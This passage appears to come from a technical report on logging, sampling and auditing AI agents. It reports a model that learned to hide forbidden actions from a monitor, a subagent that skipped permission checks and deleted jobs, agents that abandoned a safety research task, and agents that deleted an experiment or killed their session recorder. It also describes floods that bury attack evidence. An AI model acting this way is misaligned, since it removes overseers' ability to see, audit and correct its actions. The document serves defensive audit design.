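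Redaction can also destroy the text of an attack. In an instruction to send data to a certain email address, the address is the most useful evidence, but a filter for personal data is likely to remove it. A separate, encrypted copy that only a few people can open would preserve the address, but the shop would still be storing the personal data it wanted to avoid keeping.

### Reasoning that the customer never receives

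Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The provider's computers produce this text, but the provider may send the customer only a summary. One reason is to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, reports that Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4.

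Anthropic has also begun to rewrite some of the text that a model produces between tool calls. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. As of mid-July 2026, this applied only to Claude Fable 5. For a short time after that model's launch, a bug made the rewriting less effective on one service that offered the model, so transcripts from the same model could differ in how much original wording they contained.

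A paraphrase may leave out the clue the shop needs. Between the database query and the payment, the agent might write a paragraph that mentions that the price had no decimal point and was probably $480. A paraphrase could reduce this to "I found the price and will issue the refund." The shop could log every word it received and still be unable to explain the mistake. Anthropic might have the original for a while, but the shop would have to ask for it before the company deleted it, and under a ZDR agreement there might be no copy.

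Training can also make the full reasoning less useful as evidence. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the scoring software can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimates that the reasoning was mistakenly exposed to scoring in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. In tests where a monitor could read the reasoning, Mythos Preview was noticeably more successful at hiding forbidden actions, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. An investigator should therefore give more weight to tool calls and their results than to the agent's explanation of them.

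### Agents that start other agents

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, another agent with its own instructions and message list. The subagent might make thirty tool calls and then return a two-sentence answer. The main agent's transcript usually contains the request and the answer, but not the thirty calls. If one of those calls deleted a file, the deletion and the reason for it may appear only in the subagent's transcript.

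In a case from Anthropic's Risk Report, recounted on rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it either. Because of outdated instructions, the main agent started subagents that skipped the usual permission checks. Monitoring did not cover the subagents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the computers.

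People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The explanation is plausible, but a subagent that deliberately deleted other people's jobs would have left the same damage, and the two cases would call for different fixes. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers.

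One easy precaution is to write a record before a subagent starts. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that the program that launches an agent should first save the task number, the settings and the files the agent will work on in a log that allows additions but no changes. Even if the subagent had crashed a second after starting, this record would have shown that it existed, which settings it ran with and which task it belonged to, though not why it deleted the jobs.

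Actions that no monitor examined may still be logged. Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of its automated monitoring, but thezvi quotes the company as saying that it logs most of that traffic. OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring describes extending coverage to more of its training runs, and a run that was not monitored may still have left a full log.

In one case at Anthropic, the record was good but went unread. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One wrote that it would stop looking for new techniques because the task amounted to finding ways around safety monitoring, and others followed. The automated scores stayed normal. Three days later, someone opened the notebook because progress seemed slow and found the explanation.

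### When a summary replaces the conversation

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In a long session the message list eventually approaches that limit, and many agents respond with context compaction, in which the software asks a model to summarise the older messages and replaces them with the summary. For example, if the limit is 200,000 tokens, the software might compact the list when it reaches 160,000, keeping the latest 20,000 tokens unchanged and replacing the other 140,000 with a summary of 2,000. The agent then continues with 22,000 tokens and no longer has access to any details of the older messages that the summary omits.

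When software removes earlier messages from a model's input, whether the log keeps them depends on how the software saves the session. If it overwrites the saved message list with each new version, the log loses them too. If it only appends to the file, they remain, but the file may not show that the model stopped receiving them.

Suppose the shop handles a whole day's complaints in one long session. At 9 a.m., an employee tells the agent to ask her before making any refund above $100. At 2 p.m., compaction produces a summary that omits her instruction. At 3 p.m., the agent refunds $150 without asking. An investigator who has only the compacted list will find no sign of the instruction, while one who has only the original messages may conclude that the agent ignored it. The omission from the summary caused the error, so making the instruction clearer would not fix it.

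To find this cause, the investigator needs the original messages, the summary and the time at which the summary replaced them. Saving every request to the model in full would provide all three, but it uses a lot of storage because each request repeats the earlier messages. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, a single copy of the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, while the 50 requests total 2.55 million, about 25 times as much. A method that uses less storage is to save each message and summary once under its own number and, for each request, save the list of numbers it included. The list for three o'clock would contain the number of the summary but not that of the employee's instruction.

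## What happens when events arrive faster than they can be stored?

When an operator records more about each step, the logging system has more data to store and its buffer can fill sooner. Whether the buffer overflows depends on three quantities. The arrival rate, a, is the number of events that enter the buffer each second. The drain rate, d, is the number of events the system can store each second. The capacity, B, is the number of events the buffer can hold.

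If events arrive at a rate of a per second and the system can store d per second, a backlog builds up only when a is higher than d. The backlog grows by a − d events per second, so an empty buffer with room for B events fills after B/(a − d) seconds. After that, the system loses a − d events per second for as long as the rates stay the same.

Suppose the shop's order database starts returning errors and 25 agent sessions get stuck. In each session, the software around the model retries the failed query 50 times a second, and each attempt produces four events. Together the sessions produce 5,000 events per second. The logging system can store 2,000 per second, and its buffer holds 20,000. The backlog grows by 3,000 events per second, so the buffer fills in 6.7 seconds. If someone fixes the database after 60 seconds, the buffer will have overflowed for 53.3 seconds, and the system will have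 lost 160,000 of the 300,000 events. The lost events may include the record of a refund that another session made during the same minute.

A larger buffer only postpones the loss. The shop would need room for 180,000 events to lose none during this minute, and for 10.8 million if the fault lasted an hour. Averages can also mislead the people who choose the buffer size. An hour with 300,000 events averages only 83 per second, far below what the system can store, but the shop still loses more than half of the events if they all arrive in one minute.

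Event size matters too, because many buffers have a limit in bytes. A buffer that can hold 20,000 records of 1 KB each can hold only 66 database results of 300 KB each. An AI agent that logs such results can therefore overflow a buffer with far fewer events than an ordinary web server would.

### Which events survive

Sometimes the drain stops completely, for example because the disk at the other end is full. In the shop's case the buffer then fills in 4 seconds, and only 20,000 of the 300,000 events are kept. These come from the first 4 seconds of the minute if the software drops new events, or the last 4 if it overwrites old ones, so a refund halfway through the minute is missing either way.

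When the drain keeps working, both methods save 140,000 events, but they save different ones. Dropping new events preserves the first 6.7 seconds in full and about two in five events after that. Overwriting old events preserves the first 2.7 seconds and the last 4 seconds in full, and about two in five events in between. An investigator who doesn't know which method the software used could easily misread the result, for example by mistaking a sudden fall in records after 6.7 seconds for a drop in the agents' activity.

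Whether a full log should drop new events or overwrite old ones depends on what the auditor needs to learn. The earliest events usually show what set off a fault, while the latest show what state the agents were in when it ended. If an attacker causes the overflow, dropping new events hides what the attacker does next, and overwriting old ones can erase the record of how the attacker got in.

### Other ways to respond

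An operator who doesn't want to lose evidence can give up speed, disk space or the service itself.

| Response | Evidence it sacrifices | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Drop new events | Much of what happens after the buffer fills | None |
| Overwrite old events | The oldest events still waiting, which may show the cause | None |
| Slow the producer (backpressure) | None, as long as the producer can wait | Agents respond late, and some tasks may time out |
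| Spill to disk | None until the disk is full | Small at first; other programs on the same disk may later slow down or fail |
| Stop the system | Possibly the events still in memory | An outage |

With backpressure, the stuck sessions would take 140 seconds to produce the same 300,000 events, and the log would contain all of them. But sessions that aren't stuck may have to wait in the same queue. A monitor can also be delayed there. If the agent waits only two seconds for the monitor's response before continuing, a slow log could cause the agent to skip a safety check.

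Spilling to disk suits short bursts. The 160,000 lost events would take up about 160 MB at 1 KB each, which is very little on a modern disk. But the disk will also fill if the drain stays blocked for days.

### Three common systems and their defaults

An agent's tool calls result in file reads, program launches and network connections. On a Linux computer, the operating system can record these actions in its audit log. This separate record is valuable because most agents of the kind Pirch and colleagues studied write their own logs to a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite.

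Linux uses several of the responses in the table. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, puts audit events in a queue, and a separate program writes them to disk. In *audit_set_backlog_limit*, Grubb (2006) gives the default queue length as 64 events and warns that bursts of activity can overrun it. At the shop's excess of 3,000 events per second, the queue would fill in about a fiftieth of a second. The kernel can then wait for the queue to drain. In *audit_set_backlog_wait_time*, Grubb (2014) gives a default wait that works out to one minute.

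If waiting doesn't help, a setting determines whether the kernel ignores the failure silently, prints a message or halts the machine, according to Debian's *auditctl.8*. It prints a message by default, although the manual suggests that secure environments will probably want the machine to halt. Red Hat's *Kernel panic* documents a machine that halted when its backlog reached 8,193 events, one over the limit, and the error report shows one lost event. If an operator chooses this setting, a brief burst of events can take the whole service offline.

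OpenTelemetry's standard batch queue, which many agents use to send their traces, instead drops further spans once it is full. It holds 2,048 spans by default, enough for 32 runs like the 64-span SQLAssistant run. A span normally enters the queue when its step ends, so the span for the whole task tends to arrive after the spans for its parts. During an overflow, the shop might therefore keep the database query but lose the span that shows how the task ended.

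Rotation by size works like overwriting, except that the software discards whole files. Linux's audit program doesn't rotate its files by default, but an operator can turn rotation on and choose how many files to keep, up to 999. According to the manual distributed with Ubuntu, rotating more files takes longer, so the operator may also need to lengthen the kernel's queue.

With rotation, a one-minute burst can shorten the period the log covers, just as a December rush can. Suppose the shop keeps ten files of 50 MB and normally writes 5 MB a day, so its log goes back 100 days. The 140,000 events that survive the minute of errors take up 140 MB, as much as four weeks of normal records, so the log now goes back only about 72 days. It would still include the two-month-old record of the $480 refund. After a second such minute, the log would go back only about 44 days, and that record would have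 been deleted.

### What the US government's security catalogue requires

NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lets each organisation choose how to respond. Control AU-4 requires enough storage to hold logs for the retention period the organisation has set. AU-5 covers logging failures, including those caused by software errors, faults in capture and full disks. The organisation must alert named staff within a time it sets and take any further actions it has chosen. NIST's examples of these actions are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and ceasing to generate records, but it also allows an organisation to do nothing beyond the alert.

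Five optional additions make AU-5 stricter:

- a warning when storage reaches a set percentage of its capacity;
- real-time alerts for chosen failures, which NIST takes to mean within seconds;
- limits on network traffic, with the system rejecting or delaying anything above them;
- a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced service when logging fails, unless another way of logging is available;
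- a backup logging system, which may cover only part of what the main one records.

CSF Tools' *AU-5*, a web version of the control, lists the basic requirement for systems at every level of risk. The storage warning and the real-time alerts are standard only for high-risk systems, and the other three additions are not part of any standard set. A system that gives the required warnings can therefore meet the high-risk standard and still lose records in every overflow.

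Two Texas universities have different rules for full logs. TAMU-CC's *AU-5 Response to Audit Processing Failures* allows staff to overwrite the oldest records if these are past their retention period, and to stop recording only with the security office's approval. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* requires systems to overwrite the oldest records or shut down automatically, so that no incident can happen without a log. Shutting down serves that aim, but overwriting makes room for records of the next incident by deleting earlier ones, which may include records of an incident that nobody has discovered yet. TAMU-CC's rule is safer in this respect, but it needs a fallback for when the disk is full and none of the records have expired.

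Reduced service is probably the most useful of these options for an AI agent. If the shop's log fails, the software could block the payment tool and let the agent keep answering questions about delivery times. The shop would lose some convenience but wouldn't make payments it couldn't later explain.

NIST is adapting its controls for AI, including separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. According to the project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, NIST had so far released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. Until the agent versions are released, operators of agents have to adapt AU-5 themselves.

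### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024 Microsoft lost some of its cloud customers' security logs, although its services kept running normally. Business Insider first reported the loss, quoting a notice to customers that gave the dates as September 2 to 19. Microsoft's later review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, showed that some services had problems until October 3.

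The cause was a bug that Microsoft introduced when it changed its log collection service to address a limit in the service. The bug was in the program that uploads logs from each server. If the program was instructed to switch to a new destination while it was still sending data to the old one, parts of it could wait for each other forever. It then kept collecting events and saving them in a cache on the server's disk, but stopped uploading them.

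In terms of the formula, d had fallen to zero while a stayed normal. Restarting the stuck program let it upload whatever was in the cache. On some servers, the cache had filled before the restart and the program had overwritten the oldest data, which Microsoft could not recover. For example, if a cache could hold four days of events and the program was stuck for ten, the first six days were lost.

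Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5 and began periodically restarting the affected programs or servers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. The restarts made the logs more complete, though some arrived late. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company later fixed the bug by rolling back the change.

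The gaps affected sign-in and activity records in Entra, which manages customers' user accounts, and security events in Sentinel, which searches for signs of attack. They also affected Entra records that pass through Azure Monitor into Purview and Defender for Cloud. Digitpatrox also lists problems in Logic Apps, Healthcare APIs, Trusted Signing, Virtual Desktop and Power Platform. In Trusted Signing, the missing records caused Microsoft to charge some customers too little.

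Microsoft said the fault was unrelated to a security breach, and there was no evidence of attacks stemming from it, but a customer with a gap in its sign-in records still could not rule out an intruder. Sheehan said Microsoft had told every affected customer. However, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and received no notice, so they had no reason to be suspicious of two quiet weeks in their logs.

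When records can't leave a buffer, the cause can be hard to diagnose because the first error often appears at the buffer itself. On July 25, 2024, staff at the UK Ministry of Justice (2024) found that the programs forwarding their logs could not put new records in the buffer. They restarted them all at 14:59, and some logs flowed for a few minutes before the same error came back. At 15:18 someone noticed that the log store had run out of disk space, which is why the restarts had helped only briefly. Logs began to move again at 15:58, after staff had enlarged the disk by half.

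Some gaps in a log are temporary and fill in when delayed data arrives. Datadog collects logs for other businesses. During an outage in October 2025, its *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025) warned customers that their data was late and that some of them might see only a subset of it. An investigator who searched that afternoon and found nothing should have repeated the search after the backlog cleared.

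### Floods of events

A flood is an unusually large number of events in a short time. It can be an accident, as with the 25 stuck sessions, or someone can cause it to hide something. Both kinds overflow the log in the same way, so an investigator can't tell from the overflow alone whether the flood was deliberate.

A flood of events can damage an investigation even if the system stores every one. The most direct harm is that records of the flood replace others in the buffer or in rotated files, and the replaced records are lost permanently. A flood can also make evidence hard to find. Suppose a monitor raises 10,000 false warnings about the failed database queries and one correct warning about the $480 refund. All 10,001 are in the log, but an employee who reads a random 200 of them has only a 2% chance of seeing the correct one. Better searching can solve this second problem but not the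 first.

The slowest kind of harm comes through cost. If the shop's logging system could keep up with 5,000 events per second, a full day of errors would produce 432 GB. At $0.50 per GB, that would add $216 to a logging bill that is normally close to nothing. A manager might then stop recording tool results, and the shop would lack that evidence in every later incident. The Ministry of Justice temporarily made a similar cut after its disk filled, when it configured the forwarding programs not to log to the store while staff looked for the root cause.

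Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, measured displacement in operating-system audit logs. They tested three widely used collectors, programs that gather events from everything running on a computer. When one program produced a very large number of events, the collector Sysdig lost about a third of all events on a computer with one processor core and almost 99% on one with 32 cores. More cores increased the loss because they could produce more events at once, while Sysdig still handled them one at a time. Another collector, LTTng, lost nothing on one core but between 60% and 72% on 32 cores. Linux's own audit system lost nearly all events.

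The researchers then ran two websites on one server and broke into one of them while events from the other overloaded the collector. They tested three collectors, and in each series of 120 attempts, the collector recorded nothing about the intruder's connection at least 107 times. Limiting each website's processor time made almost no difference, because the busy site stayed within its limit and the collector did not separate the two sites' events.

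Jiang and colleagues also tried using a bigger buffer. With the largest buffers the computers could support, the three collectors still lost 52%, 88% and 99% of events on a 32-core machine. Buffers this large also slowed the production of events by 35%, so the computer had less capacity for its main work.

In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that audit systems researchers had designed to withstand attackers processed events so inefficiently that they produced no log entries for the vast majority of attack events. The team's own design, OmniLog, recorded a high share of these events, made the entries available immediately, and ran faster than the earlier systems.

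These studies concern operating systems under laboratory conditions. Neither they nor the incidents at Microsoft and the Ministry of Justice involved a deliberate flood against an AI agent's log. The absence of such cases is weak evidence about how often these floods happen, because a successful one would destroy some of the evidence of it. Shared buffers that can be emptied only at a limited rate are common enough that operators of AI agents should plan for this weakness.

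### Giving each source its own resources

Jiang and colleagues trace the losses to the shared collector, which treats all events alike. Their alternative, NoDrop, gives each thread (a separately running part of a program) its own buffer. When that buffer fills, the thread has to pause and process its own records, using its own share of the computer's time. A program that produces too many events therefore slows itself down without affecting the others.

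NoDrop lost no events in the tests, and the hidden break-in failed in all 240 attempts. Applications ran 6.58% slower on average than on a computer without auditing, a slightly smaller slowdown than with Sysdig. Programs that mainly calculate, such as file compression, barely slowed down, while a test that handled many small files took up to a third longer. In separate tests of basic operating-system functions, the overhead was 35%, about the same as Sysdig's.

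In tests of ordinary backpressure, where shared collectors tried to process every event, unrelated applications slowed down by as much as 59.1% on average. With NoDrop, they slowed down by 4.0%. Separate buffers without separate processing time would not have been enough, because the programs would still have competed for the processor.

An operator of AI agents could apply the same idea by giving each session its own queue and pausing only the session whose queue is full. The slowdown would probably be smaller than in these tests. If the model takes two seconds to choose each step and the software needs 5 milliseconds to store each of four records, waiting for all four adds 1% to the time. NoDrop would not replace the agent's log, because it records programs' requests to the operating system and truncates values longer than 80 bytes. It also depends on reliable transport and storage. When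 a system captures every event, the next stage receives all of them and needs its own protection against overflow.

### Quotas, reserved space and grouping

A quota limits how many events one source may add per second. If the shop allows each session 50, its 25 stuck sessions can add only 1,250 per second. The logging system can store 2,000 per second, so 750 remain for everyone else and the buffer never fills. It is better to slow down sessions that reach the limit than to drop their excess events, because dropping them would remove evidence about the faulty sessions, which are the ones an investigator will ask about.

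Jiang and colleagues doubt that fixed limits alone can solve the problem. A good limit is hard to choose because normal activity varies, and a flood from many sources can stay below each source's limit. A shop could partly address this by also setting limits for each customer and each tool.

Reserving part of the buffer protects the events that matter most. The shop might keep 2,000 of its 20,000 places for payments, approvals and the monitor's warnings. If these arrive at two per second, the reserved places last almost 17 minutes with the drain completely blocked, compared with 4 seconds for the buffer as a whole. For payments, the shop can also have the software wait until the record is safely stored before it sends any money, so that no payment goes out without a record. The delay would affect only a few actions.

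Nobody knows in advance which events will matter. In the refund case, the shop would probably have reserved space for the payment but not for the database result, which could show whether the agent misread the price. When an agent requests a payment, the software could move any preceding tool results still in the buffer into the reserved space.

Grouping reduces the number of events the log has to store but still records that they happened. Instead of 12,000 copies of the same database error, the log can hold the first and last copies in full, with their times and the total count. The software should group only events that match in every detail that could matter. If it grouped payments by tool name, one entry could cover twelve payments without showing the one for $480.

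If grouping removed 70% of the shop's events, arrivals would fall from 5,000 to 1,500 per second, and the buffer would not overflow. But grouping has to keep up with the events as they arrive. Jiang and colleagues tested an existing method that analyses how events relate to one another and can remove more than 70% of them. It processed only 2,000 events per second on each core, while the noisy program easily produced 100,000, so the analysis blocked the applications it was supposed to protect. Matching exact repeats is much simpler and should be faster, but it removes fewer events when each one is slightly different.

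### Counting losses and raising the alarm

Since no defence works in every case, the system should count what it loses. Linux's audit system counts lost events and shows the total in its status display, which AWS reproduces in its troubleshooting advice. A single total is of limited use to an investigator. If the shop counted losses by session, type of event and minute, it could tell that an overflow had removed 9,000 database errors and no approvals. The counts should be stored separately from the log, because a full disk could otherwise stop the system recording that the disk was full. Sequence numbers on the records provide a further check.

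Alerts have to suit how quickly space runs out. In the shop's case, a warning at 75% of capacity would come 5 seconds after the fault began and only 1.7 seconds before the first loss. No employee can respond in that time, so the software has to slow the noisy sessions or block risky tools automatically. When a disk fills over several days, a warning at 75% gives staff time to add space.

An alert that depends on the log can fail along with it. Azure Monitor lets customers set up alerts based on their log data, and Digitpatrox reports that the missing data in September 2024 may have affected these alerts. A rule that sends a message after ten failed sign-ins does nothing if the records of those sign-ins never arrive. One remedy is for each server to write a test record every minute and for a separate system to alert an operator when the test records stop arriving. The operator could then notice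 a stuck upload within minutes, while the server's cache still held every event.

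## What can still be learned from a sampled log?

Operators who sample discard some records on purpose to save money, rather than losing them by accident to a full buffer. OpenTelemetry's guide *Sampling* suggests the practice for systems that produce at least 1,000 traces per second, especially if most traces are healthy and similar. It advises against sampling where there are only tens of small traces per second, or where regulation prohibits dropping data.

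Agent traces can be large enough to create a storage problem at much lower rates. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured a working system that prepares price quotes for a supply chain. The median task left 715 KB on disk, but one task in ten left 81 MB or more. The average was about 56 MB per round of work, so 10,000 rounds a day, or about one every nine seconds, would add about 560 GB daily.

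### Deciding when a trace starts

In head sampling, software decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins. OpenTelemetry's method reads the last 56 bits of the trace's identifier, which are random, as a number R. It keeps the trace if R is at least the threshold T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶, where p is the sampling rate. At a rate of 1%, it keeps the traces whose numbers fall in the top hundredth of the range.

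Every program that handles the task has the same identifier for it, so they all make the same decision about whether to keep the trace. That decision has to cover the whole trace because separate decisions for each step would leave gaps. If a task has 20 steps and the software keeps each one independently with a probability of 90%, all 20 survive only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

Programs can still sample at different rates. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a front end keeps every trace, a storage service keeps 1 in 10 and a cache keeps 1 in 1,000. The three programs share R, so the front end and the storage service keep every trace that the cache keeps, and 1 trace in 1,000 is complete. If each program decided independently, 1 in 10,000 would be complete.

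An auditor can also repeat a sampling decision that was based on the trace identifier. If the payment company stored that identifier with the $480 refund, the auditor can work out whether the shop's sampler should have kept the trace. If the trace is missing even though the sampler should have kept it, sampling does not explain the loss.

The weakness of head sampling is that it decides what to keep before anyone knows how the task will turn out. OpenTelemetry recommends giving the sampler a few fields at the start of a model call, such as the type of operation, the model and the server's address. These fields would be the same for a $48 refund and a $480 one.

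### The chance that an incident survives

If software keeps each trace independently with probability p, it misses all of k traces with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and keeps at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a fault causes five wrong refunds and the shop keeps 1% of its traces, the chance that at least one of the five is in the log is 4.9%. The fault would have to cause 299 wrong refunds for that chance to reach 95%. Any particular wrong refund would still have only a 1% chance of being in the log.

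The odds are worse when an investigation needs several traces. If an attacker planted a false note in the agent's memory a week before the refund, the shop needs both sessions, and a 1% sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) describes a similar problem with queues, where a request may be slow because of the requests ahead of it.

OpenTelemetry lets an operator give related traces the same random number. If the shop derived that number from the customer's account, it would keep or discard all of a customer's sessions together, and the chance of having both would rise to 1%. This wouldn't help if the attacker wrote from a different account.

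### Deciding when a trace ends

In tail sampling, the sampler collects every span of a trace and applies rules for keeping or discarding the trace only after the task finishes. The shop could keep every trace that contains an error, a monitor's flag or a refund above $200, along with a random 1% of the rest.

The sampler cannot detect whether more spans are coming, so it relies on a timer. By default, OpenTelemetry's tail sampler waits 30 seconds and holds 50,000 traces in memory, according to pkg.go.dev's *tailsamplingprocessor* (2026). These defaults suit a web page that loads in half a second better than an agent, which can run for longer than the wait.

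Suppose the agent reads the customer's email and queries the database within 20 seconds, then waits 20 minutes for an employee to approve the refund. When the timer runs out, the trace contains no error and no payment, so the sampler discards it. If that decision is still in memory when the payment span arrives, the sampler discards the payment too, despite the rule about refunds above $200. But at 100 new traces per second, newer traces fill all 50,000 places in about eight minutes, and the decision is lost. The sampler would then treat the payment as the start of a new trace and keep it, without the database query that could explain the amount. An operator can add a separate memory for past decisions, which is off by default, but storing a decision to discard doesn't restore the earlier spans.

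A longer wait needs more space. If a service starts ten tasks per second and waits an hour before deciding whether to keep each trace, it has to hold 36,000 traces at once. At 715 KB each, they would occupy about 26 GB. If one in ten were as large as in Yu and colleagues' measurements, those alone would need at least 290 GB. When the sampler reaches the maximum number of traces it can hold, it removes the oldest by default, which in a mixed workload is likely to belong to a long task. Operators can also set a maximum size above which the sampler discards a trace immediately, and this too affects long agent runs most.

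Moving the waiting traces to disk makes longer waits more practical. Elastic, a software company that contributed this option to OpenTelemetry, tested it with a five-minute wait. Combined with a method that evaluates spans as they arrive, it cut peak memory use by up to 65% but roughly doubled processor time. With that method, the whole trace may not be available when a rule is applied. The shop could still keep any trace with a large payment, but it would struggle to apply a rule such as "keep payments that have no approval", which depends on the absence of a span.

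If several machines share the work, all the spans of one trace have to reach the same machine. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) warns that adding or removing machines can leave traces incomplete.

Rules can also discard evidence. In OpenTelemetry's tail sampler, a rule to drop a trace overrides every rule to keep it. One example in the documentation drops any trace with a "do not sample" marker, even if the trace contains an error. An operator who uses such a marker should make sure that neither the agent nor any add-on it runs can set the marker.

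### Estimating how often something happens

A random sample is more useful for measuring rates than for explaining a single case. If the shop keeps each trace with probability p, each kept trace stands for 1/p traces. Suppose a 1% sample of a year's tasks contains 12 refunds of the wrong amount. The estimated total is 12/0.01, or 1,200. The standard error is about √(k(1 − p))/p, where k is the number of such refunds in the sample. Here it is about 345, so the true total is probably between 500 and 1,900. The shop would know that it had a serious problem, but it could not identify most of the affected customers from the sample.

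Estimates are more precise for more common events. With 1,200 wrong refunds in the sample instead of 12, the standard error would fall from 29% of the estimate to 3%. OpenTelemetry's guide says that in a high-volume system a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. This holds for ordinary traffic, but harmful agent actions are often rare.

Finding nothing in a sample proves little about rare events. If there had been 299 wrong refunds, a 1% sample would have missed them all about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident only that there were fewer than 299.

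Keeping unusual traces at a higher rate distorts these estimates unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 tasks contain an error, and the shop keeps the traces of all of these and 1% of the others. The log then holds 2,000 traces with errors and about 980 without. An auditor who just counts them will conclude that 67% of tasks go wrong, when the true figure is 2%. The auditor can correct this by counting each error trace once and each of the others 100 times, which gives 2,000 tasks with errors out of about 100,000.

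To do this, the auditor has to know the probability with which the sampler kept each trace. OpenTelemetry's format stores the threshold T with each span, and *TraceState Handling* gives the formula for converting it to a weight, 2⁵⁶/(2⁵⁶ − T). OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* requires software to erase the threshold if the probability is unknown, since a wrong weight would be worse than none. The tail sampler can also record which rule kept a trace, if an operator turns this on. The rule's name alone may not be enough to determine the probability, because a trace that contains an error had a 100% chance of selection even if the random rule also picked it.

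Weights cannot correct for traces that had no chance of selection. If a shop drops the traces of all tasks from one sales channel, the sample contains no information about that channel. Losses from a full buffer also bias the estimate, because nobody knows how likely each event was to survive.

Weighting the sample cannot reconstruct a trace that the shop did not keep. If the trace of the $480 refund is missing, investigators might still find another in which the database returned a price without its decimal point. That would give them a plausible explanation to test, but they wouldn't know what the database returned in this case or whether an employee approved the payment.

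### Harmful runs that look successful

Tail sampling avoids most of this problem if harmful runs look abnormal, because investigators rarely need the ordinary traces that it discards. In conventional software, harmful runs often do look abnormal, since a failed request usually returns an error code. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes that agents can fail without any such signal. This happened in the refund example, where the payment tool worked, the customer received a polite reply and every span was marked successful.

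Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Some of the unsafe actions occurred in runs that had passed their final check. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. Another killed the process that was recording its session, and its task still counted as solved.

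A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a sampling rule built on such patterns would probably miss many too. A language model could read each trace before the sampler decides, but this is expensive and unreliable. The best of six general-purpose models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed runs. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, though every model either flagged too many good runs or missed real failures. A small model that the researchers trained for the purpose was better at locating mistakes. These were benchmark tasks, so the percentages may differ in a business such as the shop.

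Security faults can be just as hard to notice. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one in six, in which code passed its tests but did not meet security requirements. The datasets focused on security, so this rate is not an estimate for agents in general.

A sampler may also decide what to keep before a failure occurs. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. A sampler that decides after step 10 would detect no problem.

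Rules based on what the agent did are safer than rules based on whether the task seemed to go well. The shop can keep every trace that includes a payment without recognising which traces are bad. This is harder when an agent has one general tool for running commands, because listing files and deleting them both appear as calls to the same tool. Keeping a random sample of the traces that match no rule also helps, because staff can read it to estimate how much the rules miss. A rule can use only the information available at the time of sampling, but staff can search stored transcripts again with a newer model, as Anthropic did.

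### Keeping a small record of every action

Most of a trace's size comes from its text, so an operator can keep a short record of every action and sample only the bulky content. For the refund, the short record would hold the time, the session number, the tool, the order number, the amount, the receiving card in coded form, the approver and the monitor's decision. If a typical task has 64 spans and each short record takes 500 bytes, the records for one task take 32 KB. At 10,000 tasks a day, that is 320 MB, while keeping every trace in full would take 560 GB at the average size Yu and colleagues measured. Keeping the full content of a random 5% would add about 28 GB.

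With the short record alone, the shop could tell that the agent requested $480 and whether anyone approved that amount. It could also find all other refunds that exceeded the price of their orders. But it could not tell whether the email contained hidden instructions or what price the database returned. For payments, the shop might therefore keep the full content every time.

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record messages or the arguments and results of tool calls, so the operator has to add the few details that matter for each risky tool, such as the amount of a payment.

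OpenTelemetry recommends storing large or sensitive production content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The upload should happen whether or not the sampler keeps the span. If the sampler discards the span, the customer's email may still be in storage with no reference to it. Exempting the short records from sampling avoids this, as does storing the trace identifier with the content.

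There is some evidence that complete coverage can require little storage and network use. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tracing system that records something about every request by separating what traces have in common from what varies. The system reduced storage to an average of 2.7% and network use to 4.2%. Agent runs may compress less well than ordinary web requests because their text and sequence of steps vary more.

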